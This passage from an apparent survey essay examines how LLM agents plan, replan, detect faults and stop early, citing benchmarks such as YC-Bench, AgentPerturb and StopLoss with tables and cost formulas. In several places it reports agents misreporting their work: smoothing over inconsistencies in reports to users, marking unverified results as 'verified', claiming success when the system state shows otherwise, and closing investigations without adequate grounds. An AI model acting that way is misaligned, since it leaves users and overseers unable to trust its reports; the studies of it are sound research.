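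| Model | Final funds | Notes per 100 turns | Inspections per accepted contract | Contracts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 5.6 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 2.7 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.00 million | 10.6 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $409,000 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 7.2 |
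| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.1 |

Bad clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. An agent could detect them early by comparing the amount of work in a contract before and after accepting it. The best models noticed the increase and wrote a note to avoid that client. An agent that never made this comparison had to wait for the missed deadline, a week or more later, and could accept more contracts from the same client in the meantime.

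### Planning, memory or bookkeeping

In YC-Bench, the model sees only the last 20 turns and its own notes, and He et al. found that note-taking was the strongest predictor of success. But an agent that forgets which clients are bad can look them up, because one command lists every client's successes and failures at any time, and the instructions tell the agent to use it. Failing to avoid bad clients is therefore partly a failure to check records, not just of memory.

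Keeping a longer history had mixed results. When He and colleagues kept 30 turns instead of 20, three of the four models they tested earned more, and GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled. GPT-5.4 did worse because it issued fewer commands per turn and got through less than half as much work. Each of the four models had a history length beyond which its results declined.

Good notes don't help if the agent doesn't follow them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for whether a contract could meet its deadline and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four without inspecting any of them.

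Many other failures were planning errors that did not depend on hidden facts or late evidence. The agent could see how much work each contract needed and how fast each employee worked, so it could check a deadline with one division. Yet most models regularly assigned employees who could not finish in time, or spread employees over too many contracts.

YC-Bench doesn't compare fixed plans with replanning, but Gemini 3 Flash followed a nearly fixed routine in it. Every turn, it accepted a contract, assigned all eight employees, started the work and moved the clock forward. It lost money on bad clients all year, but it never went bankrupt and finished fifth.

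Newer models have beaten most of the April scores. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Claude Opus 4.7 at $1.71 million later in April. By July, according to The Aggregate Digest, Claude Sonnet 5 had reached $1.16 million, about 11 times as much as Sonnet 4.6, but ranked only ninth of 28 models.

Newer models still struggle in a harder simulation. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Spending on research or advertising reduces cash immediately, but the extra revenue can take weeks to arrive. Of 16 models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any of their three runs with more than $1 million. In their best runs, Fable 5 reached $12.6 million and Sol $11.3 million, but Sol went bankrupt in its other two.

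A program that made no model calls did better than all the agents, with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted only its computing capacity, to match recent use. The comparison favours the program, because Chen and colleagues tuned its settings in the simulator, while each agent had to learn how the market worked during the run. Still, a nearly fixed policy can beat agents that revise theirs every week if its designer has already seen how the delayed effects turn out.

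## Whether agents notice that a plan has stopped working

When a plan stops working, replanning can save the task only if the agent notices that something is wrong, blames the right cause and finds another route to the goal. If N stands for noticing, D for a correct diagnosis and R for a successful repair, the chance of managing all of them is

$$\Pr(N)\times\Pr(D\mid N)\times\Pr(R\mid N,D)$$

An agent that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time recovers in only about half of cases (0.8³ = 0.51).

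Suppose the agent in the file task compares the two exports folders just before the deletion, and the original has one more file than the copy. The agent may miss the difference. Or it may notice the difference but conclude that the copy was incomplete, so it copies the folder again, finds that the two now match, and deletes the original. This agent has changed its plan but still loses records, because a program is still writing to the folder. An agent that realises this still has to think of redirecting the address.

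### Faults with and without an error message

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared faults that return an error message with faults that return a plausible but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. The study used 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, for jobs like booking travel or looking up share prices. Agents attempted each task without faults and with four kinds of fault, which were temporary or permanent, and with or without an error message. If several tools could do the same job, the fault affected whichever one the agent called first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by happening to choose a working tool.

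Their recovery rate is how often the agent responded correctly in runs where it encountered the fault. The correct response was to retry after a temporary fault, switch to another tool after a permanent one, or stop if no other tool would work. A correct response counts even if the agent later fails the task for another reason. The table shows the average for nine models whose prompts warned them that tools might fail.

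| What the faulty tool returned | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A plausible but wrong result | 28% | 18% |

The agents did worse without the warning. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.3% of fault-free tasks but only 6.8% of those with a temporary wrong result. With the warning, it completed 43.3% of the tasks with that fault. The model could evidently handle many of these faults but rarely looked for them unprompted. However, the warning also described ways to recover, so better detection may not explain the whole gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 49.0% to 75.5% on temporary faults that came with an error message, where the recovery advice probably helped most.

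*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap. Agents detected faults that produced error messages at almost the same rate whether the right response was to retry, rebuild the plan or rewrite the call. They detected a fault that produced no error message 32 percentage points less often, missing it in 41% of trials. Sometimes they smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. Failing to notice a fault did not always ruin the result. Only a missing tool reduced recovery by a statistically clear margin.

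An agent may not react even when it gets an error message. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose command fails for lack of permission, but the agent carries on as though it had worked. In another of the paper's examples, an agent keeps using a database's old column names after someone renames the columns, because it never checks the current structure.

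These findings are a problem for any design that relies on feedback. A step-by-step agent sees a wrong result before it chooses its next action, but this doesn't help if it assumes the result is correct. An agent that replans only after an action is rejected won't replan if a wrong result comes back without an error.

### Instructions that agents do not question

Wrong information can also reach an agent before it calls any tool. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions. In each, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or inserted an error, making twelve kinds of alteration. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once in the original form and once with each alteration. Every altered task could still be solved, although the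 agent sometimes had to ask the user for a missing fact.

The average score fell by 21.8% on professional work, such as law and consulting, and by 26.4% on tasks that involved many software tools. To see whether agents noticed the alterations, Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem but stopped without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never suggested that anyone had altered its instructions, context or tools. In 13 runs, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

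This is strong evidence of how these 30 runs failed, but weak evidence of how often agents notice an alteration, because the runs are all failures and leave out any in which the agent caught the alteration and succeeded. They also come from a single model, which Xu and colleagues chose because its score had fallen furthest on the professional tasks.

Less obvious alterations sometimes did more harm. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool reduced success by 21 points, while removing a tool reduced it by five. There were only 19 cases of each, so the exact difference is uncertain. An agent discovers that a tool is missing as soon as it looks for it, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error. In the file task, the equivalent would be a delete command falsely described as moving folders to a recycle bin. An agent that trusts the description has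 no reason to check the exports folder before deleting it.

### A world that keeps changing

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested agents in a puzzle whose rules were partly hidden and changed during play. The agent has to collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. Some tiles follow a hidden rule. Touching one may produce a key if the agent has plenty of energy, or a hazard if the agent is low on energy and another hazard is next to the tile.

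Every 25 steps, conditions shift, which can change how reliably actions work and how fast energy drains. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another square. After 100 steps, the agent's own movements become less reliable and sensing uses more energy. The agent can spend energy to see farther or to reveal hidden squares.

Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, winning 50% of its games on the smallest grid, and no model won more than 38% on the largest. GPT-5.2 won 48% on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest. The four stronger models did most of their sensing in the first few steps and very little afterwards, although conditions kept shifting and the game's log recorded notable changes.

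The agents may have had good reasons to stop sensing, since it used energy and they saw new squares whenever they moved. The wins are also weak evidence of how agents cope with late changes. For the four stronger models, the average winning game lasted between 23 and 85 steps, depending on the model and grid, so many ended before the agent's own abilities changed at step 100. Some losses may have been bad luck, because only two of the three fragments are visible on the grid at the start, and the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden square.

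### From noticing a change to understanding it

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured noticing, diagnosis and revision separately. Their agents worked in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. For each task, the researchers changed something that a successful strategy relied on. For example, if the strategy saved its output to a folder, they might make that folder read-only. They left the instructions and the test for success unchanged and did not tell the agent what they had done. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and an adapted one worked.

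This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three benchmarks. Seven models attempted each task five times. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first benchmark, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. On the first benchmark, a language model judged how far each agent got in dealing with the change. The table compares two of the agents, as percentages of runs.

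| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed its cause | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Completed the changed task | 74.5 | 35.5 |
| Completed the original task | 97.0 | 71.9 |

The two models noticed the change equally often. When they noticed it, GPT-5.5 found the cause 97% of the time and Grok 69%. Successful workarounds were rare, which suggests that nearly all successful runs involved a revised strategy. If so, both models succeeded after a revision about as often as they did on the original tasks (96% for GPT-5.5 and 75% for Grok), and Grok's main additional difficulty was getting from noticing the problem to choosing a new strategy.

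The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.5 because it designed the changes and judged the runs, and the researchers discarded any changed task that it could not solve at least once. But strong performance on the original tasks did not guarantee adaptation in the other models either. GPT-5.4 mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4% and 74.2%.

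Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions stated exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. This restored 71.7% of the lost performance on average, so the agents could solve most of these tasks once they knew the relevant fact. They had the information before they started, so they didn't have to abandon a strategy they had already begun. The remaining 28% roughly measures how hard the changed tasks were even with the fact supplied.

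Thinking for longer helped some models more than others. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi K2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort. Weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed, and some ended their investigation too soon.

The transcript often already contains the evidence needed to diagnose an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors in agents' runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), something contradicted the mistaken belief or action before any symptom appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of the 68 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one case, an agent responsible for checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

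Agents in the same study responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response removed the error completely. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in a different form. All 34 runs showed a symptom, so the study would have missed agents that corrected an error before it caused one.

Agents that replan more often don't necessarily recover more often. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reports one comparison of 450 matched pairs in which agents replanned 10.4 percentage points more often in one condition than in the other but recovered no better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspected that their agents acted on rarely checked beliefs about the state. An agent that replans from the same unchecked belief can repeat its mistake.

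### Finding another route

An agent that has understood the problem may still fail to repair the plan. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, when an error message revealed the fault, the average recovery rate was 81% for temporary faults and 38% for permanent ones. Detection therefore can't explain much of the gap. A temporary fault needs only a retry, but after a permanent one the agent has to recognise that retrying is useless and find another set of tools, or recognise that none exists.

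Zhu and colleagues measured the wasted effort with a recovery cost. Let c be the number of tool calls the agent makes from the first faulty response to the end of the task, and c* the smallest number that would have been enough. For a run that meets the fault, the cost is

$$1-\frac{c^*}{\max(c,c^*)}\times S$$

where S is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that needs four calls and uses ten has a cost of 0.60, and one that fails has a cost of 1. But the reported average counts a run that never meets the fault as zero, so an agent that fails before reaching the faulty tool improves its score. The recovery rate avoids this problem by leaving such runs out.

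Agents sometimes try to fix a failing plan by doing the same thing on a larger scale. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 couldn't extract the contents of a large PDF made up of images. It kept trying to load the whole document as images until the request became too large and the run crashed. By then it had written none of the three required files. According to the paper, switching to text or summary data would have saved the task.

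An agent can repair part of a plan without replacing the rest. *SAGE* (2026) presents a planner that rewrites only the steps belonging to the failed subgoal. It recovered from failures as often as a system that replanned the whole task, but used 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls. This approach suits faults that affect only one part of the plan. If copying the photos fails for lack of space, the agent can change only that step. But if it discovers the billing program, it has to change both the copying and the deletion of exports.

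In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested plan repair on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. A model wrote a list of subgoals and then tried to achieve each by clicking, typing and searching. Another model call checked whether the subgoal had been reached. If the agent still had not reached it after several attempts, it could write one new plan, either from scratch or from its last success.

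Even with a better initial plan, whose subgoals were based on human annotations, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. In 10.4% of its failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

One round of replanning substantially raised GPT-5 nano's success, even though the new plans resembled the human ones less. The share of human steps with an exact match in the plans written in a formal language fell from 67.7% to 59.0%. This drop doesn't clearly show that the new plans were worse, because when the agent continued from its last success, its prompt told it to list only the remaining steps. Some of the missing steps may therefore have already been completed. The extra attempt may also explain some of the improvement in success. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained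 very little from replanning.

The check that triggered replanning was sometimes wrong. Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 of these checks by hand and agreed with 41. An agent that replans only at chosen moments relies on such a check to choose them. If the check misses a failure, the agent continues with a broken plan, and a false alarm may lead it to discard a good one.

Training can improve adaptation if the training tasks require it. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary terminal tasks, which raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When changed tasks made up half of the training set, success on new changed tasks rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%. It reached 37.9% when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Also rewarding certain patterns of these labels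 added at most one percentage point, and one version of the reward lowered success to 25.1%.

### Newer models

Many of these results come from models much less capable than today's best. The study by Xu and colleagues includes some of the more recent models. The table shows scores on the original and altered tasks.

| Model | Professional work | Software tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
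| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

The three models that scored highest on a general capability index, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, lost on average less than half as much as the other seven. But across all ten models, the link between capability and robustness was weak and, with so few models, not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only one point higher than V4-Flash on the index, but it lost 4.4% on the professional tasks, while V4-Flash lost 46.6%.

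Larger models may improve faster at ordinary tasks than at recovery. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. The models came from four developers and differed in more than size, so this trend doesn't reliably predict how the next generation will perform. GPT-5.5, whose size is not public, completed 70.0% of the tasks without faults and 31.2% of those with faults, rising to 43.6% with the warning.

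*DUDA-Bench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol on urban-planning problems. Agents could use error messages to find a repair, but they could miss invalid results that produced no error. They often chose a sensible analysis but failed to collect the figures it needed. They then reported that the evidence was insufficient instead of going back to collect the missing figures.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested even newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent had to question a person and then propose a plan. It was told explicitly if the plan was wrong, so it didn't have to detect the failure itself, and it could revise the plan up to twice. Revision reduced average losses from 0.60–0.98 across the models to 0.42–0.62. Most of the improvement came on the smaller tasks.

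On one group of very hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had a loss of only 0.07 when its prompt contained all the information. When it had to ask for the information, its loss was 0.88, and after the rejections it was still 0.82. The model could write a good plan, but the rejections evidently did little to help it find the facts it lacked. Similarly, the terminal agents recovered much of their performance when someone told them what had changed. So even a recent model may need more than a signal that its plan has failed.

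### Plans that agents do not follow

Advocates of fixed plans can reply that an agent with a sound plan has less need to detect and diagnose problems. This assumes that the agent follows the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent to see whether it followed its plan.

The agent had to fix bugs reported in real software projects. Its standard prompt told it to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The researchers removed the whole plan, left out a step, added steps, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, which are all old by now.

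Liu and colleagues scored compliance by combining three fractions:

$$\text{compliance}=(C\times O\times F)^{1/3}$$

C is the share of the plan's steps that the agent carried out, and O is the share that it first reached in the right order. F falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. If the agent finds the code, changes it and submits the result without any tests, C and O are both 0.5 and F is 1, so the score is 0.63.

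Devstral-small usually followed the prescribed steps in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped steps or took them out of order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the step of reproducing the bug with a test when the bug was easy, and to follow the plan more closely when it was hard. Its failed runs therefore followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, although the difference could be chance. A high compliance score doesn't by itself mean that the agent is working well.

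All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, but an incomplete plan could be worse than none. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse with no plan, because they still tended to reproduce the bug first. When the plan omitted that step, they reproduced the bug less often and fixed noticeably fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation. The incomplete plans seem to have discouraged the models from doing useful work they would have done unprompted.

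DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence for this explanation. Its success fell sharply under the plan without a reproducing test, but in 349 cases it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, and repeated format errors ended many of its runs.

Adding even sensible steps to a plan could also hurt. When the plan told agents to run the project's existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs. Liu and colleagues think the long test output distracted the model from the bug. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which suggests that some deviations happen because models overlook the plan in a long prompt.

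Following the standard plan occasionally kept an agent from fixing a bug. Each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs only when working without the plan, though just 4 to 16 of these differences remained after the researchers accounted for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the agent had followed the plan and written a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was faulty and wrongly indicated failure. The agent kept changing the code to satisfy the test and never recognized that the test was the problem.

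*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found a similar gap on web, coding and household tasks. ReAct agents told to plan in a particular way often reacted to the latest observation instead of following the plan they had declared. The researchers then built a program that made each agent carry out the type of planning it had chosen. For every combination of model and benchmark, letting the model choose still did worse than using the best single method throughout.

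The plan in the coding study was a general workflow written by designers, so the results don't show how closely an agent would follow a detailed plan of its own. They do show that an agent won't necessarily follow a plan just because it is in the prompt. An ordinary program can enforce the order of the steps, as ReWOO's worker does, but it will also carry out any mistake in the plan.

In the file task, the plan that starts by redirecting the exports address protects the records only if the agent follows it. If the agent skips the redirect, it is carrying out the original eight steps. If it copies the exports before redirecting the address, the billing program may write more records to the old folder in between, and the deletion will destroy them.

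## Why stopping early can look like efficiency

An agent that replans drops its plan but keeps working on the task. An agent can also quit the task before solving it or reaching its step limit. Quitting early saves steps, so several common measures of efficiency improve even when the agent solves no more tasks.

### How quitting changes the averages

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. It solves 50 of them in an average of 20 steps and fails the other 50 after using all 50 steps. Its mean is (50 × 20 + 50 × 50) / 100 = 35 steps per task. If it instead gives up on the 50 failed tasks at step 10, the mean falls to (50 × 20 + 50 × 10) / 100 = 15. The agent now looks more than twice as efficient, but it solves the same tasks in the same number of steps as before.

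If p is the share of tasks solved, s the mean number of steps on solved tasks and f the mean on failed ones, the overall mean is

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Quitting early lowers f. Whoever pays for the steps does save money, but the lower mean is no evidence that the agent plans better.

Averaging over solved tasks alone creates a different problem, because the mean falls when the agent gives up on the hardest tasks. Suppose ten of the 50 solved tasks took 36 steps each and the other 40 took 16. If the agent also gives up on those ten, it solves 40 tasks instead of 50, but its mean for solved tasks falls from 20 steps to 16.

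Dividing all the steps by the number of solved tasks counts both wasted work and successes, but the ratio doesn't reliably reflect lost successes. In this example it starts at 70, falls to 30 when the agent quits the tasks it would fail, and rises only slightly, to 31, if the agent also drops the ten solvable tasks at step 10. With other numbers, the ratio can improve while the agent loses most of its successes.

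### Early exits in games and simulated households

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, gave ReAct agents two ways to stop early. One was an instruction in the prompt that allowed the agent to exit. The other was an external check, in which the same model, called separately after every step, read the history and answered yes or no on whether to stop. They also combined the two, so that when the check suggested stopping, the agent received the exit instruction and decided whether to stop.

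The tests covered four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Mistral, in five environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, BabyAI, a set of text adventures and a set of planning games written in PDDL. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on ALFWorld and Llama 3.1 8B on the planning games. Steps per solved task is the average number of steps divided by the success rate.

| Way of stopping | ALFWorld, 70B: success | Steps | Steps per solved task | Planning games, 8B: success | Steps | Steps per solved task |
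|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 19.0 | 25 | 11.7% | 38.3 | 327 |
| Instruction | 61.2% | 13.8 | 23 | 6.7% | 31.4 | 469 |
| External check | 70.2% | 13.4 | 19 | 1.7% | 4.0 | 235 |
| Both | 80.6% | 17.0 | 21 | 8.3% | 32.3 | 389 |

On the planning games, the external check cut the 8B model's successes from seven games out of 60 to one. Steps per solved task still fell from about 327 to 235, because total steps fell by a factor of almost ten and successes by a factor of seven. Steps per solved task would be a reasonable guide for someone who had an endless supply of interchangeable tasks and didn't mind which ones got solved, but a hosting company can't treat its customers as interchangeable. The ratio is also very unstable here, since a second success would have halved it.

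Lu and colleagues introduced two measures of their own. Redundancy is the number of steps after the agent last completed a new subgoal, or all the steps if it completed none, and it is zero for a solved task. Progress loss compares the share of subgoals completed with and without early stopping:

$$\max(\text{progress without stopping} - \text{progress with stopping},\; 0)$$

If an agent quits after completing three of four subgoals but would have completed the fourth, the progress loss is 25 points. On the planning games, stopping early cut redundancy from 11.8 steps to 1.1, but the progress loss was 25.9 points, and the agent had made only 29.9 points of progress without early stopping. The drop in redundancy looks excellent unless it is read alongside the progress loss.

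Each measure has its own bias. Redundancy counts a step as wasted even if the agent was one action away from its next subgoal. Progress loss can't go below zero on any task, so gains on some tasks never offset losses on others. Chance differences between two runs therefore push it up. For example, the 70B model made more progress on ALFWorld with both methods than without them (84.0% compared with 81.1%), yet its progress loss was 5.8 points.

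That model is also the best evidence that early stopping doesn't always lower the success rate. With early stopping, it solved about six more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, and in fewer steps. Ending a run cannot turn a failure into a success, so the gain must have come from something else. The exit instruction changed the agent's prompt, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this made its behaviour more varied when it chose to carry on. A gain of six tasks could also be due to chance. In the other four environments, the same combination lowered the model's success rate by between 6.6 and 15 points.

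All four models are old now. The comparison between them is also uneven, because the prompt for the 8B model's external check was stricter than the 70B model's and listed conditions for stopping. That wording may have caused some of the collapse on the planning games.

### Handing over to a stronger agent

Stopping early is more useful if another model takes over. Lu and colleagues had Mistral-24B work on each ALFWorld task until the external check stopped it. Llama 3.1 70B then continued from the same point with whatever remained of the 40 steps. They report that this raised the success rate by more than 10% compared with Mistral-24B working alone for all 40 steps.

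The task-by-task breakdown suggests a smaller gain. Llama finished about 15 tasks after a handover, but Mistral alone had failed only seven of those, and the pair failed two tasks that Mistral alone had solved. That would be a net gain of five tasks out of 134.

Llama 70B alone solved 76.1%. Mistral alone solved 58.2%, so even if the handover added ten percentage points, the pair would still be well behind. The handover therefore makes sense if the stronger model is expensive or scarce, but not for maximizing success within 40 steps. It also relies on the weaker agent leaving the task in a state that the stronger one can continue from.

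### Broken plans that end early

A program that carries out a fixed plan stops after the last step, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. In the household robot tests described earlier, the hierarchical planner often stopped this way, with part of the job undone.

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) includes a version of its coding team with a fixed plan. The lead agent writes every task and assigns it to a teammate before work begins. If a teammate fails to finish, no agent can take over the task, add a repair or insert a check. This version does not necessarily save calls, because the program still contacts every teammate in every round, even those with no work. The same failure can look efficient if it ends the run early, or wasteful if it leaves the team idling.

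A badly chosen measure can reward an agent for stopping early. Ganapavarapu and Patel, whose agents planned with simulated tool results and then ran the plan without revision, proposed a measure called Execution Quality. It averages two scores. The first is the percentage of tool calls that succeed, and the second gives 100 to the agent that makes the fewest calls and 0 to the one that makes the most. One planning agent averaged 1.5 calls per task and scored 100 for Execution Quality, but its task completion score of 29.1 was the lowest of the seven agents. ReAct averaged 7.0 calls per task and scored 38.9 for Execution Quality and 41.7 for task completion.

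Adding Execution Quality to the overall score moved the planning agent from behind ReAct (30.1 to 36.1) to ahead of it (47.6 to 36.8). With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, ReAct had the best overall score of the seven agents without Execution Quality and the second worst with it. Ganapavarapu and Patel warn readers to interpret the perfect score alongside task completion. The measure also leaves out simulated calls. The agent with 1.5 real calls took 571 seconds per task, compared with 64 for ReAct, although part of that delay came from running its simulator on a laptop.

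Making fewer calls does improve efficiency when success stays the same. Huang and colleagues' guessing agents solved nearly every problem with fewer calls than the careful ones. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), agents that planned the whole task and replanned only when necessary matched the accuracy of step-by-step agents on question answering, with far fewer tokens.

An evaluator has to know which tasks the agent solved before comparing efficiency. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents that report success when the state of the system shows otherwise. They do this more often on easier tasks, where they claim to have finished after very little exploration. Language models used as judges often score these runs as successes because of the confident final message. An evaluator who relies on such a judge can count a run that ended too soon as both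 successful and efficient.

### Investigators that close the case too soon

An agent looking for a cause can stop and name one at any time, and it gets no error message if the answer is premature. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, studied ReAct agents that diagnosed failures in cloud computing systems. Both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases. Jha and colleagues give three reasons for this, but do not measure how often each applies. Agents decide too early that they have found the cause and skip the remaining steps, fail to update a plan when new evidence arrives, and forget earlier steps as the transcript grows.

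They also built an agent in which an ordinary program chose which part of the system the model examined next. The investigation ended only when no part was left to examine or the budget ran out. Whenever the model revised its conclusion about one part, the program sent it back to the neighbouring parts. With GPT-5.1, this agent found 88.6% of the true causes in at least two of three runs, compared with 11.4% for ReAct.

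ReAct read fewer than half as many tokens as the new agent, so it would have looked better if judged by tokens per investigation. But with Gemini 3 Flash, ReAct read more tokens than the new agent and was still less accurate. The new agent differs from ReAct in much more than its stopping rule, so the results don't show how much concluding early contributed to ReAct's failures.

In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) directly measured the decision to stop. They turned official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects into case files. The agent requests evidence over up to 15 turns, then either names a cause and closes the case or leaves it open and lists what is missing. In 41 of the 64 test cases with an official report, the investigators could not determine the cause.

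Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested. It closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases. In one, a small plane had hit trees after takeoff. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. Gemini closed the case even though it wrote that the precise mechanical reason was impossible to determine.

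Bi and colleagues then removed the evidence needed for a conclusion and, for comparison, removed the same number of other items. Removing the needed evidence lowered Gemini's rate of closing by only seven percentage points more than removing the other items did. Gemini's decision to stop evidently depended little on whether it had grounds for its answer.

Training a 9B model on careful investigations raised the difference to 26 points but made the model too reluctant to close cases. It left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open and closed only 44.9% of those it should have closed. After further training that rewarded correct decisions to close or leave open, it left 85.4% of the undetermined cases open and closed 81.2% of those it should have closed. When the researchers instead rewarded the quality of the written conclusion, as scored by another model, the agent learned never to close a case.

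### When quitting is right

An agent should sometimes give up. Let q be its chance of solving the task if it continues, V the value of a solution, n the expected number of further steps and c the cost of each. Let h be the chance that continuing causes irreversible harm, and L the size of that harm. The agent should continue only while

$$qV > nc + hL$$

The rule does not depend on the number of steps already taken. A run may be well worth finishing after 45 of its 50 steps, or hopeless after five.

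Under the values given earlier for the file task, deleting the exports folder without checking it loses more on average than it gains. An agent that can only delete the folder or stop should therefore stop, even if there is no penalty for further steps. After one check that finds nothing, the chance that the folder is in use is 9%, so the expected gain from deleting it is 0.91 and the expected harm is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. The agent should then continue unless the total penalty for the remaining steps is more than about 0.45.

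The rule requires comparing stopping with the best way of continuing, which the agent may not have thought of. An agent that knows it can redirect the address first should not stop. The comparison also has to cover the whole course of action, or the agent might quit before a step whose benefit comes only later, such as the redirect.

Agents tend to overestimate q. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then showed each model its own run up to each step and asked how much of the budget it still needed, or whether the task had become impossible. On runs that ended in failure, the models called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. Their estimates dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

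Ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models could therefore detect to some extent that they were failing, at least when asked.

### What a lost success is worth

A separate monitor can also decide when to stop an agent. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this, using finished runs of coding agents. At step 5 and every third step after that, the monitor reads the latest three actions and their results, estimates the chance of failure, and ends the run if the estimate reaches a threshold.

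Let g be the share of the agents' running costs that stopping avoids, m the monitor's own cost as a share of them, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor ends by mistake. The new cost per solved task, relative to the old, is

$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

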